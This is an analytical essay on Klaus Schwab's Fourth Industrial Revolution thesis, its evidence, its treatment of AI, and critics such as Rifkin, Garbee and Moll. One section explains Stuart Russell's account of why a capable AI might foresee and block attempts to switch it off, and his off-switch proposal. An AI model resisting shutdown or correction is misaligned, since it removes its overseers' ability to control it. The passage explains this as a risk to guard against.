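# Klaus Schwab's Fourth Industrial Revolution and its account of artificial intelligence

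## What Schwab argued in 2015 and 2016

The Fourth Industrial Revolution, often shortened to 4IR, is Klaus Schwab's name for a period, beginning around 2000, in which digital, physical and biological technologies combine and change whole economies and societies. Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the World Economic Forum, a Geneva organisation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He was still its executive chairman when he proposed the idea.

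*Foreign Affairs* published Schwab's essay *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2015) on 12 December 2015. His book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) came out on 15 January 2016, five days before the Davos meeting of 20–23 January, which had the theme "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The Forum had chosen the theme before the essay appeared, and its head of media announced it in November in *What is the theme of Davos 2016?* (Chantanayingyong, 2015). The essay and the book therefore look a little like briefing papers for a conference already in preparation.

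The World Economic Forum (2016) expected more than 40 heads of state and government and 2,500 leaders from business and society to attend that conference. Its report after the meeting (2016) described technology as having moved "from a supporting role to the spotlight". Schwab (2019), in *Foreword*, wrote that the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" entered common speech in 2016. He quoted the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who had promised in October 2018 that this revolution would not pass India by.

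Schwab calls the book a primer. He also calls it "crowd-sourced", because he drew much of it from the Forum's own projects and from conversations with the executives, officials and technology pioneers who attend its gatherings. Some of the evidence is therefore testimony. For example, he bases his claim that companies are struggling to reorganise around digital technology on what their leaders tell him.

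### The four revolutions

Schwab starts a long way back. About 10,000 years ago people turned from foraging to farming and put the strength of animals to work beside their own. From the second half of the eighteenth century, machines took over from muscle. In the present revolution, Schwab writes, "enhanced cognitive power is augmenting human production". His scheme in the book runs like this:

| Revolution | Dates | Technologies | Change |
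|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 1760 to about 1840 | steam engine, railways | mechanical production |
| Second | late nineteenth to early twentieth century | electricity, assembly line | mass production |
| Third | from the 1960s | semiconductors and mainframes (1960s), personal computers (1970s and 1980s), internet (1990s) | digital computing |
| Fourth | from the turn of the twenty-first century | mobile internet, small and cheap sensors, artificial intelligence and machine learning | fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies |

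The details differ slightly between the two texts. In the essay, Schwab credits water power as well as steam for the first revolution and traces the third to the middle of the twentieth century. Railways are an odd trigger for a revolution that starts in 1760, since the first public steam railway opened in 1825. These problems don't weaken the argument much, because Schwab acknowledges that scholars define the first three revolutions in various ways, and the first three rows serve mainly to place the fourth in a series.

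Schwab defines a revolution as abrupt and radical change, in which new technologies and new ways of seeing the world transform economic systems and social structures, although the abruptness "may take years to unfold". By this definition, a clever machine is revolutionary only if the economy and society around it change too.

### From the smart factory to the whole economy

Germany already had a programme named for a fourth stage of industry before Schwab made his argument. Industrie 4.0, which promoted digitally connected factories, had its public debut in 2011 at the Hannover Fair, an industrial trade show. According to *Industrie 4.0*, a page from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, a working group presented its recommendations to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the same fair on 8 April 2013. Three industry associations set up a joint body the next day to coordinate the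 work. The academy describes these events under the heading "Towards the fourth industrial age".

Schwab takes from this programme the idea of the "smart factory", where physical machines and virtual systems cooperate flexibly across global supply chains, so that a plant can tailor each product to the customer who ordered it. He treats the factory as one example of a much broader change. He sorts the technologies to watch into physical (autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, advanced robots, new materials), digital (chiefly networked sensors, blockchains and online platforms) and biological (gene sequencing, gene editing and the design of organisms by writing DNA). Readers often miss the difference in scale and treat the two ideas as synonyms, according to a later article, also titled *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs.

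Schwab bases his case for a new revolution on how the technologies on the list combine. One of his examples is bioprinting, which combines 3D manufacturing with gene editing to produce living tissue for repair. Researchers had already printed skin, bone, heart and vascular tissue, and he expected printed liver cells for transplants to follow. In the essay, he describes the third revolution as "simple digitization" and the fourth as "innovation based on combinations of technologies".

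Schwab also concedes that every innovation in the book depends on digital power. There would be no gene sequencing, he says, without advances in computing, and no advanced robots without artificial intelligence, which itself needs computing power. A sceptic can fairly ask why biological and physical advances that all run on computers do not belong to the computer revolution.

### Velocity, scope and systems impact

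Schwab knew that some academics and professionals saw only the third revolution continuing. He answered them with three reasons, which the essay lists as velocity, scope and systems impact. (In the book the second becomes "breadth and depth".)

Velocity is Schwab's claim that earlier revolutions moved at a linear pace and this one moves at an exponential pace. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same proportion, so the yearly gains keep growing. He attributes the exponential pace to a densely interconnected world and to new technology that helps people make newer and more capable technology. Scope is his claim that the changes disrupt almost every industry in every country and alter "who" people are as well as what they do, including their sense of privacy and their ideas of ownership. Systems impact means that entire systems of production, management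 and governance change, whereas a lesser innovation would change one trade or product.

Schwab's reasons support one another. The first complete human genome sequence took more than ten years and cost $2.7 billion; by 2015 a laboratory could produce one in a few hours for under $1,000, partly because of computing. Cheap sequencing produces data from which doctors may learn to fit a cancer treatment to a particular tumour. If progress in one field speeds up progress in the next in this way, then the breadth of change adds to its speed, and institutions built for slower change come under strain in many sectors at once. Schwab therefore wants "agile" governance, with regulators who adapt continuously. This is a serious argument, and the fact that computers are old does not refute it.

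Schwab's evidence for the velocity claim is thinner. He points to the iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007, and to the 2 billion smartphones in the world by the end of 2015. He also cites the cost of storing a gigabyte for a year, which fell from more than $10,000 to under three cents in two decades. These are striking numbers for digital goods, but he states the claim without giving growth rates for steam or electricity that would show those revolutions were linear.

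Schwab makes one direct comparison across revolutions. He says the spindle, the hallmark of the first, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread worldwide in less than a decade. He gives no source, but the numbers match research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Porter's New York Times column *Technology and Economic Prosperity* reported their estimates as 119 years for the spindle and seven for the internet. The later version of their paper gives 130 and six, according to a 2018 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*

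*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies 25 technologies in 139 countries, and its method makes clear what these numbers measure. For each technology, it traces use over time relative to the size of the economy, such as telephone lines relative to GDP, and finds that the curves have much the same shape everywhere. If telephones came late to a country, its curve is shifted to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. If the country has few telephones for its income, its curve is shifted down, which gives the intensity of use. The spindle and internet figures are average lags, so they measure when a technology arrived but not how many people got to use it.

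Schwab claims that new technologies are spreading both faster and "more widely" than before. Research supports the claim about speed but points the other way on width. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them, with a larger gap for recent technologies than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper that added newer digital and energy technologies, found almost the same figure. Schwab himself notes, just before his sentence about the internet permeating the globe, that 4 billion people, more than half the world's population, have no access to it.

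The comparison also has a dating problem, because Schwab's scheme puts the internet in the third revolution. It shows the third revolution spreading faster than the first, but it isn't direct evidence about a fourth. The lags don't suggest a sudden break either. Between the spindle and the internet, Marginal Revolution lists lags of 110 years for ships, which the paper dates to 1788, and 29 years for synthetic fibre, from 1931. Four technologies are a small sample, but they seem to show a long decline that was well under way before 2000.

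### Detroit and Silicon Valley

Schwab's case rests on returns to scale as well as speed. He finds these returns "equally staggering" and illustrates them by comparing the three largest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three largest in Silicon Valley in 2014. The last two rows below come from dividing his figures.

| | Detroit, 1990 | Silicon Valley, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
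| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue per employee | about $208,000 | about $1.8 million |
| Market value per employee | $30,000 | about $8 million |

Marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, explains the pattern in the table. A carmaker needs more steel and labor for each additional car. A company that sells software or runs a search engine can serve another customer for almost nothing, so its revenue can grow much faster than its staff. Schwab adds that some of these firms, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, need little capital to start.

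Schwab credits the figures to a Financial Times article by James Manyika and Michael Chui. The same numbers appear in McKinsey Quarterly's *Competition at the digital edge*, which specifies that the revenues are nominal, or not adjusted for inflation. Schwab omits this detail. US consumer prices rose by roughly 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, so Detroit's three carmakers took in about $450 billion in 1990 when measured in 2014 dollars, or about $375,000 per employee. This adjustment reduces the gap in revenue per worker from nearly nine to one to a little under five to one, and the two groups no longer have "roughly the same revenues".

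Five to one is still a large gap, and the comparison does establish that a few digital firms can reach enormous sales with a small payroll. But it does not support Schwab's further claim that a unit of wealth now takes far fewer workers to create than it did 10 or 15 years earlier. Revenue includes the value of what a firm buys from its suppliers, so a company that pays a contractor to assemble its devices counts the full sale in its revenue but leaves the assemblers out of its headcount. Market value, where the contrast is most dramatic, reflects what investors expect a firm to earn in future, not what its workers produce today. The sample also consists of the biggest winners in one industry and the ageing leaders of another. If the whole American economy had been moving from Detroit's ratio towards Silicon Valley's, output per hour should have surged. Yet Schwab himself reports that US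 labour productivity growth slowed from 2.6 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 1.3 percent in 2007–2014.

The digital giants look less exceptional when somewhat more companies are counted. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *An Analysis of Job and Wage Growth in the Tech/Telecom Sector* (2017), the revenue of the ten largest technology and telecom companies equalled 5.5 percent of US GDP in 2016, compared with 5.7 percent for the ten largest industrial companies in 1979. Payrolls can also take decades to grow. The same paper reports that Ford had 14,000 workers at its Highland Park factory in 1914 and more than 180,000 across the company by 1955.

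In the essay, Schwab calls inequality the greatest societal concern of the revolution. He argues that consumers gain first, because a phone now lets them book a flight or hail a cab at almost no extra cost. He expects a "supply-side miracle" to follow, as transport, communication and trade become cheaper. But the largest rewards go to innovators, investors and shareholders, and online platforms concentrate those rewards further, since a marketplace that already has the most buyers attracts the most sellers. He foresees a job market split between low-skill, low-pay work and high-skill, high-pay work. He declines to predict whether machines will destroy more jobs than they create, though he thinks history suggests some of both.

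### When it began, and who controls it

Schwab opens the essay by saying that the world is "on the brink of a technological revolution", but in the book, published a month later, he writes that the revolution "began at the turn of this century". On a charitable reading, the two statements can be reconciled if the technologies date from about 2000 and most of the upheaval lies ahead. The book's remark that the world is still "at the beginning" fits that reading. The essay fits it less well, because in it Schwab also describes the revolution as already disrupting nearly every industry.

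If the revolution began in 2000, the weak productivity growth after 2007 is evidence against Schwab's conviction that it will prove as powerful as the previous three, but not if it has barely started. Schwab responds to the slowdown by suggesting that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. He then relies on the later date, saying that people are "only just beginning to feel the positive impact".

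Schwab is also inconsistent about how much control people have over technology. He writes in the book that technological innovations are about to bring momentous change throughout the world, "inevitably so". Yet in the introduction he denies that technology is an outside force beyond human control, and he rejects the choice between accepting it and doing without it. He recognizes this tension at the end of the first chapter, where he argues that inevitable disruption does not leave people powerless, because shared values and policy can still turn the revolution into "an opportunity for all".

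It is coherent to hold that the disruption comes regardless and that politics settles who benefits. But this gives people less control than the essay does, where citizens, consumers and investors guide the evolution of technology itself through their daily decisions. One of Schwab's two main concerns in the book is that the world lacks a "positive and common narrative" about the revolution, which it needs to avoid "a popular backlash against the fundamental changes underway". He does not consider there that the backlash might be one way people exercise control.

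## How Schwab's account treats artificial intelligence

In the introduction to his 2016 book, Schwab puts artificial intelligence first in his list of the revolution's emerging technologies, ahead of robotics, the internet of things and seven others. In the first chapter, he counts it among the features that distinguish the new period. He writes that it is "all around us", in self-driving cars, drones, virtual assistants and translation software. He attributes its progress to growing computing power and the large amount of data now available, much of which people leave behind online.

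The second chapter, on the technologies that drive the revolution, has no heading for AI. Its digital section covers only sensors, platforms and blockchain (a ledger shared across a network of computers). AI appears within other entries, first as something that improves autonomous vehicles and then, under biology, as IBM's Watson, a system that helps doctors choose cancer treatments. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the press release for the book, also leads with products: mobile supercomputing, intelligent robots and self-driving cars.

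Discussing AI alongside cars and hospitals makes some sense if it is an ingredient of everything, but this arrangement lets Schwab skip the questions of how AI works and how far its abilities might go. The reader learns more about graphene than about AI. His one attempt to explain AI is muddled. He says that algorithms learn from trails of data, and that this lets computers "self-programme and find optimal solutions from first principles", but learning from data and reasoning from first principles are close to opposites. He sees "the greatest challenges" for social norms and regulation in biology, where scientists can now edit the genes of human embryos, rather than in AI.

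### Work, weapons and prediction

Schwab writes most about jobs, which he says technology affects in two opposing ways. In the destruction effect, automation replaces workers, who must use their skills elsewhere or go without work. In the capitalization effect, demand for new goods and services grows and creates new occupations. The outcome depends on which effect is larger and how quickly each arrives. He thinks automation may take over some or all of the work of lawyers, financial analysts, doctors, journalists, accountants, insurance underwriters and librarians "sooner than most anticipate".

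Schwab also passes on an observation from Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, that outsourcing made work easier to automate. Companies had spent years breaking jobs into simple, well-defined tasks so that they could outsource them. Such tasks are easier to monitor, and the monitoring yields better data for designing an algorithm to do the same work.

Schwab cites the estimate by Osborne and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey that 47 percent of US employment is at risk. Yet he also says that in "the vast majority of cases" the new technologies will enhance human labour and thinking. He gives no evidence for this claim, which fits poorly with the estimate. He expects social and creative skills to protect workers for a while, but adds that this "may not last", because software can already write news stories that readers cannot tell from human ones.

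Schwab predicts that weapons able to identify targets and open fire without human intervention will become increasingly feasible and will challenge the laws of war. His example is the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry robot with two machine guns, which guarded posts in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Human operators controlled it at the time, but he notes that it could identify and engage people independently once programmed to.

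The passages on identity are looser. Schwab asks how much freedom people would have, or feel they had, if a machine could predict what they would do in any situation, and whether they might begin to act like robots themselves. He also raises the possibility of machines "thinking ahead of us or even out-thinking us". His examples are Amazon and Netflix recommendations, dating and job sites, and a robot doctor with a near-perfect diagnostic record. The doctor is a fair example of a machine that outperforms a person at one task. But people can ignore the advice of all these systems, so the examples address only the narrower question of whether people should trust an algorithm over a friend.

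### Whether AI "can be controlled at all"

Schwab raises the possibility that people could lose control of AI only once in the book's main text, in a quotation. After warning that new discoveries could be "manipulated to serve special interests", he quotes a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The article was about superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human abilities. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the article's title as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

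Schwab introduces the quotation with a worry about manipulation by special interests, which is a worry that the wrong people will control AI. This fits only half of the quotation, because the four scientists' long-term worry is that nobody will control it.

Schwab then turns immediately to the founding of OpenAI, which he calls "one interesting development in this area". Its founders had announced it on 11 December 2015, the day before *Foreign Affairs* published his essay, as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in committed funding. Schwab presents it as a case of technology empowering people, and quotes its co-chair Sam Altman's hope that AI would be "made freely available to everyone". Giving everyone access is a sensible remedy if the danger is a monopoly, but it does not help, and may well make things worse, if the danger is that no one can control the technology.

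The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's founding, makes that objection with a thought experiment. Anyone can build a nuclear weapon from the parts of a Model T engine, but a mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. Well-meaning elites, pleased that no country can monopolise the weapon, send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The analogy assumes that AI is about that dangerous, which is the point in dispute, but it does show that wide access and safety are separate goals. The non-profit model that Schwab admired also changed in 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-seeking arm.

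The other mention is in the appendix, which reproduces material from a 2015 Forum survey report. There, "Existential threat to humanity" is listed without explanation as the last of eight negative impacts of AI in decision-making, after job losses, hacking and "Falling foul of the algorithm". The same page includes a forecast that processors would match the human brain's processing power in 2025 if they kept improving at their past rate, but nothing connects the forecast to the threat.

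Schwab never describes how people might lose control of AI. He doesn't consider a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal or one that resists correction, so he proposes no policy for either. The phrase "loss-of-control" appears in his discussion of government, where it refers to officials who cannot keep up with events.

### Agile governance

Schwab's general remedy is agile governance. In what he calls the "old world", officials had time to study an issue and set a framework from the top down. Now technology changes before they finish. He wants regulators to adapt continuously and keep learning about what they regulate, in close collaboration with business and civil society. They should run policy experiments and learn from them, allowing for "failure and missteps". They should also blend two legal approaches, one that permits whatever the law does not forbid and one that permits only what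 the law allows. He wants frameworks resilient enough to outlast the next invention, rather than constant rule changes, and "more space for stillness" in which officials can think.

This is reasonable advice for a ride-hailing app. A city can let the service start, see what happens to drivers and passengers, and correct the rules a year later. The method depends on mistakes being small enough to survive and reverse. A regulator would need to choose the second legal approach and demand evidence of safety before allowing a system that its makers might not be able to switch off. Schwab says that governments must blend the two approaches but gives no rule for deciding which technologies belong under which. The principles he reprints from one of the Forum's councils cover on-demand work, tax, professional licensing, privacy, internet access and unequal technical knowledge, but not AI.

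Schwab goes further in the section on international security. He thinks treaties "will surely be needed", but he expects regulators to lag behind the technology and suggests that the private sector and non-state actors may have to lead. He is writing about dangerous technologies in general, so this shouldn't be read as his plan for AI, though it matches his enthusiasm for OpenAI. The suggestion has an obvious weakness, because the companies that would set the standards are the ones that profit from loose standards. It also clashes with the rest of the section, where Schwab warns that destructive power is spreading from governments to non-state actors. His model of successful restraint there is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments negotiated.

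### AI as one disruption among many

If AI is one disruption among many, the natural response is to adapt to it as to any other. Workers learn new skills, companies reorganise, and governments make their rules more flexible. Schwab's closing chapter asks leaders to cultivate four kinds of human intelligence: contextual, emotional, inspired and physical. Adaptation matters a great deal for jobs, inequality and public services, but focusing on it takes the technology's arrival as given. It leaves aside whether developers should build certain systems at all, what they should have to prove beforehand, and who could stop them.

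Schwab argues for optimism on the grounds that the challenges of the revolution are "of our own making" and it is "thus in our power to address them". That inference holds for tax law and school curricula, but not for the case that Hawking and his co-authors raised, where people make something they cannot then control.

Schwab's 2016 book puts work at the centre, which sets it somewhat apart from the wider discussion that adopted his label. Simos, Konstantis and colleagues (2022), in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power*, examined about a hundred articles on computers and automation from three science magazines and two newspapers, dating from the early 1960s to 2020. In the earlier decades, writers tied AI to a coming "post-industrial" society and worried chiefly about work. By the 2010s they wrote of an AI revolution, which they understood as a fourth industrial revolution, and the ethics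 of AI had largely displaced questions about work. The study covers a small set of influential English-language publications, so its finding may not hold elsewhere.

Schwab had good reasons to treat AI as one of many technologies. In January 2016 it was reasonable to rank AI alongside gene editing, since AlphaGo had yet to beat a world champion at Go. Some dangers also come from combining technologies, as in autonomous weapons, which put AI in drones. Most importantly, a Davos meeting about superintelligence would have seemed like science fiction to many ministers and executives. A meeting about their industries and workforces gave them a reason to listen, and it also covered AI.

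The Forum followed up with a podcast episode, *A glimpse into the future of widespread artificial intelligence*, in which it discussed general AI and the question of control with Russell (2017), by then a member of its council on AI and robotics. On a later Forum podcast, he said that companies should not build AI as capable as humans unless they already have a way to keep control of it. The Forum gave a prominent critic a platform that few others could offer. It is much harder to establish whether the leaders in the audience changed their plans because of it.

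### The 2018 book

The World Economic Forum (2018) published Schwab's sequel, *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which gives AI and robotics their own chapter. Schwab wrote the book with Nicholas Davis, the Forum's head of society and innovation, and they produced this chapter with the council Russell belonged to. Oddly, they place it under "Reforming the Physical World", next to advanced materials, 3D printing and drones, while blockchain and the internet of things are in the digital part.

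Unlike the first book, the chapter includes an account of how control could fail, in a guest contribution by Russell. People give a machine an objective and a method for achieving it, but, like King Midas, they cannot completely specify what they want. A capable enough machine will then achieve the objective in a way they hate. Switching it off may not work, because the machine can foresee the attempt and prevent it. It needs no survival instinct to do this, because it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off. Researchers call this the value alignment problem.

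Russell proposes making the machine pursue whatever its human owner truly wants, while leaving it uncertain about what that is. It learns by watching what people do. Such a machine would accept an off switch because, by its own standard, it expects to do better when the owner can use the switch. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If it waits for the owner to decide, a well-informed owner will allow the action when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

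The result assumes that the machine is uncertain what its owner wants, because a machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting. It also assumes that the owner judges well. In this example, if the owner makes the wrong call 40 percent of the time, the value of waiting falls back to 2. Russell offers the idea as a "glimmer of hope", but admits that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes it hard for a machine to learn their values from their behaviour.

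Schwab and Davis mention that long-term forecasters warn of existential threats from AI, and they direct readers to Russell's advice on setting goals, but they also write that "we may be worrying too much" about superintelligence in the near future. The issues they call most pressing are ethical standards, policymakers' lack of expertise, and ways of resolving conflicts over AI. They note that governments may regulate products that use AI while leaving AI research unregulated, but they do not say whether that should change.

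Elsewhere the sequel does revise the first book's assumptions. In 2016 Schwab had called the new technologies "first and foremost tools made by people for people", but in the sequel he and Davis reject the view that technologies are "mere tools" with predictable and controllable consequences. They also make agile governance more specific by proposing committees to coordinate oversight and an international convention to evaluate new technologies. These would cover every emerging technology, with AI as one of many. Schwab and Davis advise businesses to experiment, and commend a Japanese farmer who used machine learning to sort the family's cucumbers.

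### The Intelligent Age

AI becomes the main focus in *The Intelligent Age*, an essay Schwab published with the World Economic Forum in September 2024. He writes that the world is "no longer just in the throes of an industrial shift" and has entered an era driven by AI, quantum computing and blockchain, but nearly all of his examples are about AI, in medicine, farming, finance, city management and translation. The essay also announced the theme of the January 2025 Davos meeting, "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age".

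Schwab made the new ranking explicit in TIME in 2024, before that meeting. He called AI the "linchpin" of the transformation and a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity and the steam engine, spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. He classed quantum computing, biotechnology and blockchain as "intelligent" technologies because AI enhances and enables them. In 2016 he had described AI as one of many innovations that depended on digital power, not as a technology that others depended on.

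This changes Schwab's argument as well as the label. His original case for a fourth revolution rested on the fusion of many technologies. If AI plays the part that steam and electricity once played, the case depends mostly on a single technology.

The comparison with steam and electricity suits the economics of AI better than its risks. Both spread through whole economies, and owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. But an electric motor has no objective and cannot anticipate that someone will turn it off, so the comparison leaves out the problem that Russell had described in Schwab's 2018 book. Schwab's 2024 essay lists more dangers than before: displaced workers, inequality, energy use, bias, misinformation and rivalry between powers. The list omits loss of control over AI. He now asks policymakers to "work quickly" on regulation and calls for international frameworks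 to govern AI, a firmer position than his 2016 suggestion that companies might have to lead.

In *The End of Business as Usual*, published in TIME in October 2025, Schwab (2025) referred again to steam power and electricity. By then he had also written a book called *The Competitive Enterprise in the Intelligent Age*. He warned in the article that intelligent systems could "either amplify humanity or diminish it". He argued that the outcome depends on the motives of business, because firms that pursue only efficiency will replace people, while firms that pursue meaning and innovation will elevate them. He also repeated his words from 2016, "The choice is ours".

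The Forum has not fully abandoned the older name. In a box on the web page that carries the September 2024 essay, it presents the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation as its response to the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

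## Critics who deny a fourth revolution, and the replies

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and the economy who has advised the European Union, made the best-known objection to Schwab's idea. *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme* (Rifkin, 2016), published in the *Huffington Post* on 14 January 2016, responds to Schwab's *Foreign Affairs* essay and does not mention Schwab's book. Rifkin accepts most of what Schwab says about the disruption that digital technology causes, but objects to calling it a fourth revolution.

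### Rifkin's case for a third revolution

Rifkin first answers Schwab's claim that the new technologies blur the lines between the physical, digital and biological. He argues that digitization has always done this by reducing sounds, images, machines and living things to information, which networks can then recombine. On this view, the bioprinter that Schwab admires is not a new kind of technology, because it turns data into tissue much as a CD player turned data into music in the 1980s.

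Two of Schwab's colleagues at the Forum, Thomas Philbeck and Nicholas Davis (2019), defended the distinction in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs. They call the fourth revolution "epi-digital", meaning that its technologies form a new layer on top of digital ones. The computers of the third revolution ran on the electricity and telecommunication networks of the second, but people still treat the two revolutions as separate. Similarly, they argue, robots, gene editing and neurotechnologies depend on computing but do more than send, store and process data, because they act on bodies and surroundings.

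This argument refutes the idea that whatever depends on computers must belong to the computer revolution. It is weaker against Rifkin, who could reply that industrial robots were already acting on their surroundings in the 1960s. Much of Philbeck and Davis's evidence also consists of predictions, such as that neurotechnologies "may soon augment" human abilities.

Schwab's three reasons for counting a fourth revolution are velocity, scope and systems impact. Rifkin says all three have marked digital technology for decades, ever since Intel's chips began doubling in capacity and halving in cost. He argues that they were not new even then, because the first revolution turned a farming society into an industrial one in less than four decades, though Schwab's dates for that revolution span eight. He also asks whether Schwab would have announced a second revolution partway through the first, while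 the first one's defining technologies were still in use.

Industrial revolutions overlap, so an unfinished third revolution doesn't rule out a fourth that has started. Schwab points out in his book that nearly 1.3 billion people, 17 percent of the world's population, still lacked electricity and so had yet to experience the second revolution fully. Rifkin himself expects the move from the second revolution to the third to take thirty to forty years, with many companies working in both ways at once. To rule out a fourth revolution, Rifkin needs to show that no new set of defining technologies has appeared, and he has a test for this.

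In his view, an industrial revolution happens when new forms of communication, energy and transport emerge together and combine into one system that manages, powers and moves economic activity. He applies this test to three revolutions. The last row of the table applies it to a fourth, using technologies from Schwab's lists.

| Revolution | Communication | Energy | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | steam-powered printing, telegraph | coal | steam railways |
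| Second | telephone, radio, television | centralized electricity, cheap oil | motor vehicles on national roads |
| Third | internet | renewable energy on a digital network | GPS-guided and soon driverless vehicles |
| Fourth, from Schwab's lists | mobile internet | renewables, energy storage | autonomous vehicles |

The bottom two rows are almost the same, which is good evidence for Rifkin's view that Schwab has counted one revolution twice. But the table also weakens Rifkin's case, because in 1995 only the communication entry in the third row was in place. People had the internet, but they drove petrol cars and got most of their power from fossil fuels. By Rifkin's own test, the digital revolution was not yet an industrial one, and he does say that the full system is still under construction. Someone could just as well end one revolution with the spread of computers and start another when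 computers reached energy and transport, which would put the break close to where Schwab puts it.

The test fits the first revolution awkwardly too. National railways and the telegraph arrived in the 1830s and 1840s, about when Schwab's first revolution ends, so the test leaves out the early cotton mills. Rifkin also doesn't explain why communication, energy and transport should decide what counts as a revolution, and these categories leave out gene editing.

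Rifkin objects to the timing. He thinks digitization has "barely begun to run its course", and he allows that some later technology might deserve to be called a fourth revolution. He does not use the word "rebranding". GroundUp's *WEF has no answers for job losses*, a South African commentary published just after the Davos meeting, comes closer to that charge, describing the fourth revolution as a name for what people used to call the microchip revolution.

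He also had his own label to defend. His book *The Third Industrial Revolution* came out in 2011, and in the summer of 2015 he made much the same case, partly in the same words, in Wharton Magazine's *Welcome to the Third Industrial Revolution*. His own organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, calls him a principal architect of the European Union's long-term plan for a Third Industrial Revolution economy. This helps explain why he thinks it matters whether the revolution is the third or the fourth, though it doesn't make him wrong. His third revolution is a building programme for renewable energy and the networks to share it, and a government that believes the revolution is over has less reason to pay for it.

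### A phrase from 1940

In the online magazine Slate the week after Davos, Elizabeth Garbee showed that the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was more than 75 years old. Albert Carr applied it to modern communications in *America's Last Chance* (1940). Later writers applied it to atomic energy in 1948, to electronics in 1955 and to computers in the 1970s. In 1984 another author credited the economic historian Walt Rostow with using it for the information revolution.

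Schwab was therefore mistaken when he wrote in his September 2024 World Economic Forum essay on the Intelligent Age that he had coined the term in 2016. He had used it himself in December 2015. Garbee observed that the phrase had never gained any economic, social or political capital, but it soon did when Schwab made it famous.

The five earlier announcements of a fourth industrial revolution do not make Schwab's wrong, but they show how loosely people count these revolutions. Anyone who called electronics the fourth in 1955 was counting three before it. Several of these writers counted computing as the fourth, whereas Schwab counts it as the third.

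Garbee's sharper point is that an exponential pace does not by itself set the present revolution apart, because steady percentage growth of any size is exponential. A quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 41 percent, roughly the rate at which computer chips improved, doubles in two. After 20 years, the first has grown by about half and the second is nearly a thousand times its original size. The argument from velocity therefore depends on how fast the growth is.

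The rate doesn't obviously support Schwab's case, because chips were already improving at about that pace in the 1970s, during the third revolution. To show a break around 2000, he would need a rate that rose then, or fast growth that spread to fields outside computing. Genome sequencing is his best candidate. By his figures, the price fell from $2.7 billion to under $1,000, which is more than 21 halvings. If that took the 12 years after the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, the price halved about every seven months. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the first figure covers a whole research programme and the second a single test, but the velocity claim needs this kind of evidence.

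### Moll's five criteria

Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, has gone further than Rifkin or Garbee. He takes the first revolution as the model and works out what made it one. He proposed five criteria in *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021) and set out the history behind them in *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022):

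1. A technological revolution, with widespread and connected innovations. In the first revolution this was the steam-powered textile factory.
2. A change in the labour process, or what workers do all day. They now operated large machines.
3. New relations in the workplace and between classes. Factory owners faced a new working class.
4. New community and social relations. Poor people left the land for the factory towns.
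5. A global shift in trade and power. Enslaved people in America grew the cotton for British mills, whose cloth undercut Indian spinners.

Moll finds all five in the second revolution, with its assembly lines, legal trade unions and planned cities, and again in the third. He finds no such transformation for a fourth. Middle-skill jobs fell from 42 percent of employment in OECD countries in 2000 to 32 percent in 2019, and American unions represented 20 percent of workers in 1983 and 10 percent in 2020. Moll treats both declines as trends that began in the third revolution and have continued.

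This standard is demanding but reasonable. Schwab can hardly object to it, since he too defines a revolution by what happens to the economy and society, and Philbeck and Davis write that industrial revolutions "shift entire systems of power". But Moll argues, following social historians, that people can recognise a revolution only after a long period, once they can see that the change was fundamental. By that rule, nobody writing in 2022 could rule out a revolution that began around 2000. It was also too early for Schwab to be "convinced", after 15 years, that this revolution would match the previous three.

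In a later paper, *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, Moll (2023) sets society aside and examines only the technology. He searched Google and Google Scholar for the phrase and listed every technology associated with it until no new ones appeared. His two surveys, in July 2020 and August 2021, covered more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles. Artificial intelligence, machine learning, robotics, big data and the internet of things were among the technologies named most often, and blockchain joined them in the second survey. Moll then traced the history of each technology.

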